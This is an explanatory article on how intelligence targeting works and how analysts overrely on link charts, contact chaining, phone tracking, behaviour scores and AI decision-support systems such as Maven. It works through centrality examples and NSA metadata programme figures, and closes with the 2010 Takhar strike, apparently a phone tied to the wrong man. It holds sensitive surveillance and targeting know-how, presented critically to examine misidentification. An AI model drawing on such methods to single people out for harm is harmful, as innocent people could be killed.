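# Overreliance on network analysis and pattern tools in intelligence targeting

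## How intelligence targeting works and what overreliance on its tools means

Intelligence targeting means using collected information to decide which people, places and objects an armed force may attack. Analysts do much of this work at desks far from the fighting, using diagrams of who phones whom, handset trackers, programs that score behaviour, drone video and, most recently, large language models. These tools let a military examine far more people and sites than its staff could by hand. They also produce errors, and analysts sometimes trust the results more than they should. This overreliance can lead a military to kill someone who had no part in the war.

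NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use its capabilities. The United States entered a reservation to this definition because its own is narrower, requiring that a target "performs a function for the threat". Calling someone or something a target in the US sense is therefore a factual claim, and somebody has to establish, for example, that a man carries messages for an armed group or that a building houses its radios. According to US Air Force doctrine, analysts usually cannot observe function directly and may have to speculate about it.

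### From the first record to the strike

The United States publishes more of its targeting procedure than most countries do. *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual of the US joint forces, describes a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the attack. A single case moves through the cycle roughly as follows.

Agencies and military units start by collecting communications, either the content or only the metadata, which means records such as phone numbers, times and locations. They also collect images from drones and satellites, and tips from informants. An analyst then picks out a lead from this material, such as an unfamiliar phone number that called a known commander twice in a week.

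Analysts and targeteers (specialists who analyse targets and match them to weapons) then develop the lead. They open an electronic target folder and fill it in three stages, each requiring a minimum set of data. Once the folder meets the intermediate standard, the person or site goes on a candidate list. For a person, much of the work is establishing a pattern of life, the routine revealed by repeated observation, such as where he sleeps, whom he visits and when his children are at home.

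The next step is target validation, which in the broad sense means checking, before approval, that a candidate is what its nominators think it is and that the law permits an attack. US doctrine splits this check in two. "Vetting" assesses the accuracy of the intelligence behind the target. In "validation", in the narrower American sense, a board or similar body checks the candidate against the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fight) and the commander's guidance. Outside intelligence agencies do the vetting, but only if the commander asks, and their findings do not bind the commander. *JP 3-60* makes vetting optional on the ground that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention away from the riskiest cases. A candidate that nobody has marked as risky can therefore reach the board after only the command's own quality control.

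The joint force commander, or a delegate, approves the final prioritised list. Schools, hospitals and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list, which works only if someone keeps it current. When the collateral damage estimate exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Aircrews receive their targets in a daily order that takes three to four days to prepare. After a strike, intelligence staff assess whether it had the intended effect, but that assessment does not establish whether the man killed was a courier.

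Fleeting targets go through a faster version of the targeting process, which the Air Force calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It may have to be completed in minutes, and the operations staff on duty must validate the targets themselves.

The analyst, the lawyer and the commander each answer a different question about the same folder. The analyst judges whether this is the right person or place. The lawyer judges whether the force may attack it, assuming it is what the folder describes. The commander decides whether to attack it, given the likely gain and harm. A lawyer's reasoning can be sound even if the barracks in the folder is really a school. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, as saying "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That can be true even when only the software has answered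 the analyst's question, so it gives little assurance that the target is the right one.

### The tools, in the order a case meets them

A case often starts with a link chart, a diagram of people, phones or places and the recorded ties between them. Analysts extend it by contact chaining, moving from a known phone to its contacts, then to those contacts' contacts. The chart shows that a tie exists, but the analyst has to find out what it is, since a commander also phones his cousin and his mechanic. *JP 3-60* places social network analysis in the phase that weighs the effects of a strike, after validation. Using a chart to decide who belongs to the group in the first place is a much more demanding use of it.

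Selector tracking follows a particular phone. A selector is any identifier an agency can track, such as a phone number, SIM card or handset number. Tracking gives the phone's location but doesn't establish who is carrying it.

Some agencies also run programs that produce a behaviour score, which measures how closely a phone's travel and calls resemble those of known members. The score doesn't show how many innocent people resemble a courier just as closely, so the analyst must learn that from other sources. Video surveillance then provides most of the pattern of life. It shows people, cars and courtyards, but the analyst must interpret what the people are doing, such as whether they are holding a meeting or sharing a meal.

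Later in the process, a decision-support system combines all this and proposes or ranks options for a person to choose from. The main American one is Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, then identified the unit best placed to strike and generated plans for it. The analyst must add the age of each record under each icon, which is dull work and easy to skip.

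The newest tool is the language-model assistant, which uses a large language model to search, summarise or draft. Anthropic's model Claude was used in Maven during the 2026 war with Iran, but accounts of its role differ. The Independent says it identified points of interest without explicitly creating targets, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In either role, someone still has to read the reports behind its summaries.

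One phone record can pass through nearly all of these tools, adding a line to the chart, raising the score, putting an icon on the map and producing a confidently worded sentence in a summary. The file then appears to hold several pieces of evidence when it holds only one.

### What overreliance is

Overreliance means giving a tool's output more weight than its accuracy and its independence from other evidence justify. Suppose a program flags 90% of the phones that couriers carry and 10% of the phones that other people carry. A courier's phone is then nine times as likely to be flagged as anyone else's (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so an analyst who sees a flag should multiply her earlier odds that the phone is a courier's by nine. If she multiplies them by fifty, she has overrated the program's accuracy.

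Now she runs another program with the same figures. If the two make their mistakes independently, two flags together deserve a weight of 9 × 9 = 81. If both work from the same call records and go wrong on the same phones, the extra flag adds nothing and the right weight is still nine. An analyst who writes "two systems agree" and reasons with 81 is overrelying, even though she has judged each program's accuracy correctly. Corroboration has to come from a source whose errors do not depend on the errors of the source it supports. (The odds she starts from depend on how rare couriers are, which for suspicion scores can matter more than anything else.)

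Most researchers use a simpler test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behavior, while trust is a feeling. People can rely on a tool more than they trust it, because they also use it to save time or lighten their workload.

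Grading reliance on a tool by its outcome works in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer, but much less well for a strike. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) illustrates the problem with two identical loan applications. The software gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as right in one case and wrong in the other. The paper proposes grading the strategy instead, by whether the person could expect the tool to do better than they would alone. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time makes no mistake in deferring to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the system is wrong. A definition by weight follows the same idea but also considers whether the sources are independent, which matters more for an analyst with six connected tools than for a loan officer with one.

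An analyst may follow a tool about as often as she should but in the wrong cases, because she cannot tell its good results from its bad ones. Urging her to be more sceptical does not help if she does not know which results to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures the loss from following a tool in the wrong cases separately from the loss from following it too much or too little.

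### Telling overreliance from its neighbours

An analyst might have to decide whether the man carrying a certain phone is a courier. A link chart connects the phone to a commander, and a scoring program ranks it near the top of its list. She reports that two sources agree, though both results come from the same month of call records. If the man turns out to be a courier, she was right by luck and still overrelied on her tools.

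Suppose instead that she works carefully. She has a voice match, an informant who knows nothing about the phone, and video of the man collecting a package, all pointing to the same person. That morning he lends his phone and car to his brother, who looks like him, and the brother dies. The outcome is terrible, but she didn't rely on any tool more than was justified. A bad outcome is a reason to look for overreliance, but not proof of it.

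*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow or wait for an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence. A formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, reproduced in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, and others include a vendor's inflated accuracy figure and a commander who allows four minutes per target. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the resulting error. An analyst commits a commission error when she acts on the system's wrong advice, for example by passing on its label of a car as the courier's even though live video shows a family getting into it. She commits an omission error when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the system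 might fail to alert her that a phone has changed hands, and she never plays the recordings with the new voice on them. Omission errors are harder to find later because the file contains no false statement to trace.

*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can occur without any software. After hunting this courier for a year, our analyst watches plain video of a man shifting a bag from one shoulder to the other and logs it as a handover. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, finds this bias in two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in August 2021.

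Real cases can be harder to classify. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof blames automation bias, because the ship's Aegis combat system had marked the airliner as a fighter and the crew accepted this despite contrary data. But the crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and people who expect an attack may see one without a machine's help. Kahn and colleagues' example of harm from a bias *against* automation also involves the Aegis system.

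*Plain bad data* is a separate problem. If a clerk swaps two digits when registering a SIM card, the software shows exactly what the register holds, and the analyst cannot know it is wrong. She has not overrelied on anything. But if the register was nine years old and its date was shown at the top of her screen, she had bad data and also overrelied on it.

The opposite failure is underreliance, in which an analyst distrusts a tool that is right. For example, a program may correctly warn that a phone has a new owner, but the analyst dismisses the warning because the program gave two false ones the week before, and a stranger dies. Ibrahim and colleagues list a tool's past errors and users' overestimates of their own ability among the causes of underreliance. From outside, this death looks the same as one that follows an omission error, but the two errors have opposite remedies.

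To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what the analyst thought before seeing the software's result. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and changes their mind. If the person already agreed with the advice, that method cannot show whether they relied on it. So unless someone recorded the analyst's earlier view, a finding of overreliance in a real case is partly a guess.

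### What the public evidence can show

Doctrine describes how targeting should work, but an official investigation is usually the best source on what happens in practice, because investigators can question the crew, read the message logs and replay the video to work out who knew what at which minute. However, a military that investigates itself also decides what to redact and whether to publish. In July 2026, members of Congress were still demanding the findings on a February strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

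Leaked slides show what an agency had built by a certain date, or what it wanted its own managers to think it had built. An error rate on a slide is fair evidence that someone ran a test, but it is weak evidence about the program in daily use and no evidence that anyone fired a missile because of the program's output.

Unnamed officials talk before official reviews are released, but their accounts can change. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the Minab error. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review were listing overreliance on AI among several causes, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The later officials may have known more, but readers had no document to check either account against.

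Experiments can isolate a tool's effect on people's judgement because the researchers know the right answers and can compare people with and without the tool's advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, for example, correct software advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. An inquiry into a single strike can't produce figures like these, but prescribing experiments don't reproduce a difficulty of targeting, which is that people try to hide from the analysts.

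The failures that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. A wrong strike becomes news when the dead are children or aid workers, when reporters can reach the place, or when somebody films it. If the military kills a farmer in a remote valley and records him as a fighter, he doesn't appear on any list of errors. Most correct identifications also stay secret. Known cases can therefore show how identifications fail, but not how often. Crootof cites a much broader review of more than 2,000 incidents, which attributed half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. But that review includes only recorded harm, and "misidentification" covers soldiers who misread a figure through a rifle scope as well as analysts who trusted what they saw on a screen.

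## Reading a link chart

A link chart usually begins with one phone or person that somebody already suspects. The analyst puts a dot on the screen for it, adds a dot for each number or person in contact with it, and draws a line for each contact. Some lines come from phone companies' records. Others come from an informant who saw two men eating together, or from the address book of a phone that soldiers took in a raid. Unless the analyst marks the source of each line, they all look the same, and a reader has to open the record behind a line to see the evidence for it.

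Call records contain the least information of these sources. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, 2014), an independent US agency, described the records that American phone companies were then giving to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. Each record gave the date, time and length of a call and the numbers involved, but no names, addresses or content. A line drawn from such a record might mean that one phone reached another for forty seconds on a Tuesday morning. The caller could have been ordering an attack, asking about the rent or dialling a wrong number. The record also doesn't establish who held either phone, a question people disputed bitterly after a 2010 air strike in Takhar, Afghanistan.

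The analyst also makes choices that the finished chart doesn't show, such as how many calls make a tie and whether a call from three years ago still counts. If she doesn't know that a man uses two SIM cards, he appears as two people. Two brothers who share a handset appear as one person with the friends of both.

The first dot on a link chart can be a mistake. Before NSA analysts could start a search from a phone number, an official had to find "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a terrorist group. PCLOB's example of sufficient evidence combines one report that a person emailed a suspect in furtherance of terrorist activity with another that gives a phone number for that person. If each report is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, the number is a sound starting point about 81% of the time.

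The rule was not always followed. The Inspectors General (internal watchdogs) of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) jointly reported that typing errors had put the wrong selectors under collection. They also described an "alert list" of numbers that the NSA compared with incoming phone records. The NSA had told a court that every number on the list met the suspicion standard, but for most of them nobody had made that finding.

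### Who looks important

Network analysts have several measures of who matters most on a link chart, called centrality measures. The simplest is degree, the number of ties a person has. Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. For each pair of other people, the software finds the shortest path along the recorded ties. A person who lies on the only shortest path gets one point. If several paths are equally short, a person gets a fraction of a point equal to the share of those paths that include that person. In symbols, a person *v* scores the sum of σ_st(*v*) ÷ σ_st over every pair *s* and *t* of other people, where σ_st is the number of shortest paths between them and σ_st(*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*.

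Suppose a chart has seven people. A, B and C all call one another, and so do D, E and F. X is the only link between the two groups, through ties to A and D. Each of the three people in one group needs X to reach each of the three in the other. That makes nine pairs, so X has a betweenness of 9. A scores 8 because B and C must both go through A to reach X, D, E and F, and D scores 8 for the same reason. Everyone else scores 0.

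An analyst looking at this chart could easily conclude that X must be the courier, because he hardly phones anyone yet connects two cells.

Suppose B and E meet every week at the market but never phone each other. If the analyst learns of this and adds the tie, the scores change completely.

| Person | Degree before | Betweenness before | Degree after | Betweenness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
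| A | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

X drops from first to fifth of seven, though nothing about him has changed. He still gets one point for lying on the only shortest path between A and D, and half a point each for lying on one of the two shortest paths between A and F and between C and D. The plan to separate the two groups by removing him would also fail, because B and E would still connect them.

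A false tie can be as damaging as a missing one. If the recorded call between X and A was a wrong number, deleting it lowers X's score from 9 to 0, because his only remaining tie is to D.

The new tie raises the degree of B and E by one each and doesn't change anyone else's. In a student thesis, Lucchese damaged data on six networks of company directors in fifteen ways and also found degree far more resistant than betweenness. Company directors don't hide their board seats, though, so the result may not hold for people who conceal their ties. Degree can also mislead an analyst, since the busiest phone on a chart may belong to a taxi firm.

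*On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt, 2006) describes an experiment on how quickly centrality scores lose accuracy when the data contain errors. The researchers generated random networks of various sizes and densities, then separately tested the effects of randomly deleting ties, deleting people, adding ties and adding people. Accuracy declined smoothly and predictably as errors increased. This is fairly good news, because it suggests that an analyst who knew the error rate could put a confidence interval around each score.

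A smooth average decline across many random networks is less reassuring to an analyst with a chart of one armed group, because that single network could still change suddenly. The gaps in the chart are also unlikely to be random. For example, if a commander who knows about phone surveillance sends notes by hand while his cousin phones many people, the cousin moves to the centre of the chart and the commander to the edge.

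The choice of whose records to collect also distorts a link chart. Suppose an agency obtains the full call records of one suspect, who has 40 contacts, and nobody else's. The chart is a star with the suspect in the middle. He has a degree of 40, while each contact has a degree of 1. Every route between two contacts runs through him, so his betweenness is 780 (the number of pairs among 40 people), and everyone else's is 0. If the agency had collected only his dentist's records instead, the dentist would be in the middle and have the highest scores.

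Collecting more records spreads this distortion without removing it. If the agency next obtains the records of five of the 40 contacts, those five will look far more important than the other 35. People near the point where collection began will generally look too central, because analysts have seen more of their ties. Analysts can fairly compare only people whose records the agency collected equally fully. Even then, a high score isn't corroborating evidence, because the software computes it from ties already on the chart.

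### How a chain grows

Contact chaining extends the chart one step, or "hop", at a time. In the NSA system that PCLOB describes, an analyst entered an approved number, called a seed, and the software returned every number in direct contact with it. She could then look at those numbers' contacts, and at the contacts of those contacts, but the software blocked a fourth step. The NSA maintained that every such search started from a specific number. SKYNET, another NSA program, instead scored phones on their patterns of travel and calls.

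The number of people in a chain grows quickly with each step. If everyone has 40 contacts and none of them overlap, the first step reaches 40 people, the second adds 1,600 and the third adds 64,000, for a total of about 65,600. PCLOB used 75 contacts each, which gives 5,625 phone numbers at the second step and more than 420,000 at the third. If the analyst is looking for a group of 200 and the 65,600 people include every member, the group is still only about one in 330 of them, and all the others are also within three steps of a known commander.

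People's contacts overlap, because friends and relatives also call one another, so a real chain reaches fewer people than multiplying contacts suggests. If each person has 40 contacts and none overlap, three steps reach 65,640 people. If half of each person's contacts are already on the chart after the first step, three steps reach 16,840, which is about a quarter as many but still far too many to investigate.

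Shared hubs have the opposite effect. Suppose one of the suspect's 40 contacts is a pharmacy that 5,000 people phone. The second step then brings in 5,000 customers, three times as many people as the other 39 contacts bring in combined. Each customer is now two steps from the suspect, and any two customers are two steps from each other, although all they have in common is that they use the same pharmacy. Helplines, banks and phone companies' own service numbers have the same effect on a larger scale. NSA technicians could remove "high volume" numbers before analysts searched the records. But a cutoff that removes a bank's helpline will probably leave in a village mechanic with 150 customers, and one low enough to remove the mechanic may also remove a real organiser.

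Figures from a later US programme suggest how much hubs may matter. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of call records and limited the NSA to records within two steps of an approved starting point. *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) notes that 40 court orders in 2016 and 40 in 2017 still brought in hundreds of millions of records. In 2018, according to the chairman of PCLOB, 14 orders produced 434 million records involving more than 19 million different phone numbers, most of them presumably at the second step. FCW, a government technology news outlet, put the number of people targeted at 11.

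That is roughly 1.4 million numbers per order. Every phone would need nearly 1,200 contacts to reach that many in two steps, even with no overlap. With 40 contacts each, the total would be only 1,640. Some targets may have had several phones, and the orders covered months of calls. But few individuals talk to 1,200 others, so businesses and automated callers probably account for much of the total.

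Errors also spread along the chain. In a three-step chain with 40 contacts each, one false contact at the first step brings in 40 people at the second and 1,600 at the third. The 2015 programme produced false contacts. FCW reported an official's account that records showed phone number A in contact with phone number B when the two had never been in contact. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records obtained under the programme since 2015, because it could not separate the good ones from the bad. A statement by members of PCLOB says that data errors came back even after the agency had worked hard to fix them.

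Stopping at the first step would avoid most of this growth, but investigators would miss connections among a suspect's contacts. PCLOB gives the example of a suspect, A, who often phones D, E and F. Looking only at A's calls, an investigator has no basis for choosing among the three. The second step might show that E and F also phone each other, always around the time one of them has spoken to A, while D has no tie to anyone else A knows. The investigator would then have a good reason to look at E and F first, though they could also be A's sisters passing on news of their mother.

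Under the secret programme that preceded the court-approved one, NSA analysts could follow chains of contacts more than two steps from a target, but they decided that this was "not analytically useful", according to the Inspectors General of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended cutting the court-approved programme's limit from three steps to two.

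### How often the leads proved useful

The best public figures on contact chaining come from that earlier programme, the President's Surveillance Program. It began in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, when President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect phone and internet metadata, and the content of some international communications, without court orders. The agency sent the FBI leads known as "tippers". Most were American phone numbers that analysts had connected to al-Qaeda or its affiliates through metadata, so the results of these leads are a fairly direct test of the method.

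The FBI ran two statistical studies in 2006. It counted a lead as significant if it led agents to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or develop an informant who could report on terrorists. In a sample of leads from about October 2001 to December 2005, 1.2% met this standard. The second study examined every lead from August 2004 onward and found no significant ones. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette says the second batch came from the programme's wiretaps. If so, the second study's result is not evidence against chaining.

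The 1.2% does not measure the leads' precision, the share that pointed to real members of the group, because a lead to a real associate might count for nothing if the FBI already knew of that person. But the inspectors general report that most leads had no connection to terrorism. Analysts had also already filtered the data heavily, since the NSA estimated in 2006 that they would see only about one in every four million phone records in the database.

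Some recipients found the leads hard to use. FBI agents complained of too little detail about the foreign suspect at the other end of the chain, and some doubted that a lead was enough to justify opening a national security investigation. CIA officials said much of the reporting was vague or lacked context.

PCLOB examined the court-approved programme that followed, which collected American call records in bulk. The intelligence agencies had cited twelve cases as successes, and the board sorted them by what the records had contributed, with some cases counting more than once. In seven cases the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots. In five they indicated that a suspect or plot abroad had no American contacts, which saved investigators' time, and in four they helped the FBI rank urgent leads. The records arguably led to a previously unknown suspect in only one case.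 He had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The board knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot.

The board gave little credit for confirmed details because, in nearly every case, the FBI had obtained the same information by other means. Someone validating a target might value that confirmation more, but only if the FBI's version came from a separate source, such as an informant. A subpoena to the phone company that supplied the NSA just produces a second copy of the same record.

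The narrower programme that Congress created in 2015 did no better. It ran for three years, cost over $100 million and was dormant by the time the board reported in 2020. It gave the FBI information it did not already have only twice. In one case the FBI vetted a person and took no further action, and in the other it opened an investigation.

All these figures concern phones in the United States, where very few people belong to any terrorist group. A chain that starts from a commander's phone in a district full of his fighters should contain a larger share of real members. No military has published a comparable count of what its chains produced, so the size of the difference is unknown.

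### The case for charts

Robert Mueller, who directed the FBI during the President's Surveillance Program, told the inspectors general that a low "percentage of hits" was no reason to dismiss a programme. He said the bureau had to follow every lead and that the value of any one intelligence programme is hard to quantify. This is reasonable for an agency trying to prevent a rare catastrophe. Making 82 fruitless inquiries to find one real terrorist may be justified when each takes some hours of an agent's time and intrudes on a stranger's privacy, but the same argument cannot justify putting those 83 numbers on a list of candidates for attack.

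*Social Network Analysis as an Approach to Combat Terrorism* points out that terrorist organisations are mostly loose collections of people with no army-style hierarchy to map. Without ranks, relationships are much of what an analyst can study. Encryption strengthens the case for studying relationships because metadata becomes more important when analysts can no longer read the messages, as PCLOB's chairman noted in 2020.

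The most common example is the map of the September 11 hijackers by Valdis Krebs, a management consultant. In *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, Krebs (2002) used public reports to chart the people around the 19 dead men. Mohamed Atta, the ringleader, ranked first on degree, betweenness and closeness, which measures how few steps separate a person from everyone else. Krebs wrote that "These metrics support his leader status", according to Connor in *Run the program, join the dots and find the terrorist*. Krebs had started with two men, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, whose travels in Southeast Asia in 2000 had already drawn the attention of intelligence agencies, as Lawfare recounts. By Krebs's later account, all the other hijackers were within two steps of that pair.

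It seems that a few weeks of chaining in 2000 could have exposed the plot. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time of the attacks, made a similar claim to the Senate in 2006. He said the agency would almost certainly have identified and located the two men if the President's Surveillance Program had been in place.

Recognising the other seventeen is a different problem from finding those two, however. If everyone has 40 contacts, two steps from two people reach about 3,280 others, and the seventeen would be one in every 190 or so. Krebs did not have to pick them out, because they were already known after the attack. The version of his map in Netzschleuder (2020), a catalogue of network data, contains 62 people, who are there because journalists had tied them to the hijackers after the event. Atta's scores have the same problem as the star-shaped chart, since reporters looked harder at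 him than at almost anyone else. Krebs himself called the map incomplete and wrote that charting a covert network to prevent a crime is much more difficult than charting one afterwards for a prosecution.

The search for Saddam Hussein in 2003 is better evidence, because the people drawing the charts did not know where he was. According to the US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual of 2006, analysts and commanders in the 4th Infantry Division spent that summer diagramming everyone related to Saddam by blood or tribe. The diagrams led them to lower-ranking but trusted relatives and clansmen who were sheltering him and moving him around the countryside. Soldiers raided the people on the chart and used what they learned from each raid to correct the chart and choose the next target. On 12 December they caught a close aide, who told interrogators where to look, and the next day soldiers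 pulled Saddam out of a hole near the town of ad-Dawr.

The chart clearly helped, but the analysts' task was easier than in many targeting cases. They were looking for a known man, Saddam, and never had to decide from a stranger's contacts whether he belonged to the enemy. Many of the chart's lines were family ties, which neighbours could confirm and which did not depend on who was holding a phone. Most importantly, the raids produced prisoners, who could contradict the chart. When it was wrong, soldiers broke into the wrong house and perhaps detained the wrong man. That is a serious harm, but they could discover the mistake by questioning him and partly undo it by releasing him. An air strike based on the same evidence would kill the man who could have explained why his number was in the commander's phone.

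## Tying a phone to a person

To turn a chart of phones into a chart of people, someone has to decide who uses each phone. This work, called identity resolution, means deciding which records belong to the same person. An analyst can mistakenly split one person's records into two files or merge two people's records into one. Merging is more dangerous in targeting, because the combined file can list one person's crimes alongside another's whereabouts.

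### Cards, handsets and users

A SIM card is a small chip that identifies a subscriber to the phone network, and the phone number is tied to the card. The handset has its own serial number. The network normally receives both the card's and the handset's identifiers when a phone connects, so its records can show which card was in which handset at a given time. This link between card and handset is usually reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

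The link from the SIM card to a name is weaker. The name might come from a registration form, an entry in somebody's address book, an informant, or a man who gives his name during a call. A registration form shows only the name of the person who bought the card, or of the person whose papers the buyer was carrying. Phone companies don't record who is holding the phone at a given moment.

Everyday habits break the link between a phone and a person. If a father and son share a handset, the son may use it to call a commander, while it spends every night beside the father's bed. A man who sells his handset in the bazaar passes its history on to the buyer. If he first moves his SIM card into a new handset, an analyst tracking the card is still following the right man, but one tracking the old handset is following the buyer. People also lend SIM cards and give them away.

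A name is of limited help in identifying a phone's user. If 50,000 men live in a province and one in 500 has the name an informant reported, 100 men share it. Aliases add another problem, because an analyst who knows that fighters use false names can dismiss any name that doesn't fit her theory as an alias, so no name can count as evidence against it.

Sometimes analysts track a phone that doesn't belong to the person they want. A leaked NSA newsletter in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* describes a team in Iraq that tracked the phone of a man's wife to find him. The team persuaded a battalion to act, and the battalion had drafted a plan when the phone travelled back north. The tracking gave good evidence of the phone's location, but using that to find the husband meant assuming that his wife had the phone and that he was with her.

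### The Takhar strike

The best-documented case of a phone being tied to the wrong person is an American air strike in Takhar, a province in northern Afghanistan, on 2 September 2010. Kate Clark investigated the strike for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, and published her findings in *The Takhar attack* (2011). She interviewed survivors, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the US Special Forces unit that carried out the attack.

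The unit told Clark that the operation began with information from a detainee in US custody, according to extracts from her report in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011). This eventually led the unit to identify one of the detainee's relatives, Muhammad Amin, as the deputy shadow governor of Takhar, the second-ranking official in the Taliban's parallel government there. By monitoring mobile phones, the unit also mapped a cluster of people connected to the Taliban and to the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an allied militant group. Clark's network later confirmed that Amin was the deputy shadow governor.

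Amin had been calling several numbers in Kabul. The analysts came to believe that the SIM card for one of them had passed to Amin, who was now using it and "self-identifying" as Zabet Amanullah. The man on that phone gave that name, and the analysts took it for Amin's alias.

But Zabet Amanullah was the man's real name. He was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and later worked in human rights. He also knew Amin, so a call between them could have been innocent. That summer he was in Takhar helping his nephew, Abdul Wahid Khorasani, run for parliament.

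On the morning of the strike, six vehicles were crossing a remote mountain range on their way to campaign events. An F-16 dropped two bombs and a helicopter gunship then opened fire, according to the journalist Stephen Grey's summary in KPBS's *Kill/Capture* (2011). Ihsanullah, a schoolteacher in the last vehicle, said in Grey and Edge's *Kill/Capture* (2011), a documentary for the American television series Frontline, that the helicopters fired at people who had survived the explosions. According to Clark's summary, reproduced in *Targeted Assassinations AAN* (2011), the strike killed Amanullah and nine others and injured seven people. Khorasani was among the injured.

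### One man or two

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ISAF, announced the same day that it had struck a senior member of the Uzbek group. ISAF Joint Command's *Coalition forces conduct precision strike against senior IMU member in Takhar province* (2010) says the strike followed "careful planning to ensure no civilians were present". Ten days later, a team of ISAF officials and representatives of two Afghan ministries finished a review. ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) names the target as Muhammad Amin and concludes that he was in the car, although the team could not rule out civilian casualties. The team had seen no campaign material on the outside of the car in the aircraft's video. Such video can help show that the aircraft hit the intended car, but the wrong man could still have been in it.

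General David Petraeus, who commanded the international forces, was even more certain. When Grey asked why the military thought it had the right man, Petraeus replied that "we didn't think in this case, with respect, we knew". He cited days of constant aerial surveillance, confirmed by other intelligence. A NATO spokesman quoted in *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO's Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011) cited nearly six months of tracking and confirmation from a family member. A US official told Grey and Edge that insurgents had said after the strike that the Americans had killed the intended target.

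Little of this evidence clearly bears on the disputed point, which is whether Amin was the man using the phone. If the surveillance began with the phone, it followed whoever was carrying it. A relative could truthfully confirm that Amin was the deputy shadow governor without knowing anything about a SIM card in Kabul. The insurgents may have been repeating the news, since Amin says he learned from the media that the attack was meant for him. Within three days the military was itself reporting his death as fact. A release on DVIDS (2010), the US military's media service, says another Taliban commander had replaced him.

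US officials also told Grey and Edge that Amanullah had led a double life and that his real name was Muhammad Amin. This is hard to reconcile with the unit's account of the SIM card. If Amanullah had been Amin all along and the Kabul number was his, Amin would have been phoning himself. Both accounts can be true only if a third person had owned the card and then passed it to Amin, who was already known in Kabul as Amanullah.

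The strongest evidence on the other side is that Amin was alive after the strike, when Michael Semple, a former UN official with 20 years' experience in the region, interviewed him in Pakistan. Semple could in principle have met an impostor, but the Special Forces had given Clark biographical details about their target, and she checked these against accounts from the interviewee and two other independent sources, according to a reply by her network quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011). The network concluded that the interviewee was the real deputy shadow governor, from a recognised Takhar family, and was still an active Taliban commander.

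Amin also said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the attack, and that Amanullah had explained why he was supporting Khorasani. If that call took place, they were two different people. The only published evidence for the call is Amin's word, and he is not a neutral witness, but the military was monitoring these phones and was well placed to check whether it happened.

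Amanullah's travel fits the military's account. CJR's *What Really Happened in Takhar* (2010) quotes the chief of the district where the strike took place as saying that Amanullah had recently returned from a long trip to Pakistan, and ISAF said its target had come from Pakistan that spring. But a great many Afghans travel to Pakistan, so this is weak evidence that the strike killed Amin. ISAF also reported weapons in the car, but the article points out that Rustaq had seen years of violence and that election workers would be foolish to travel there without armed protection.

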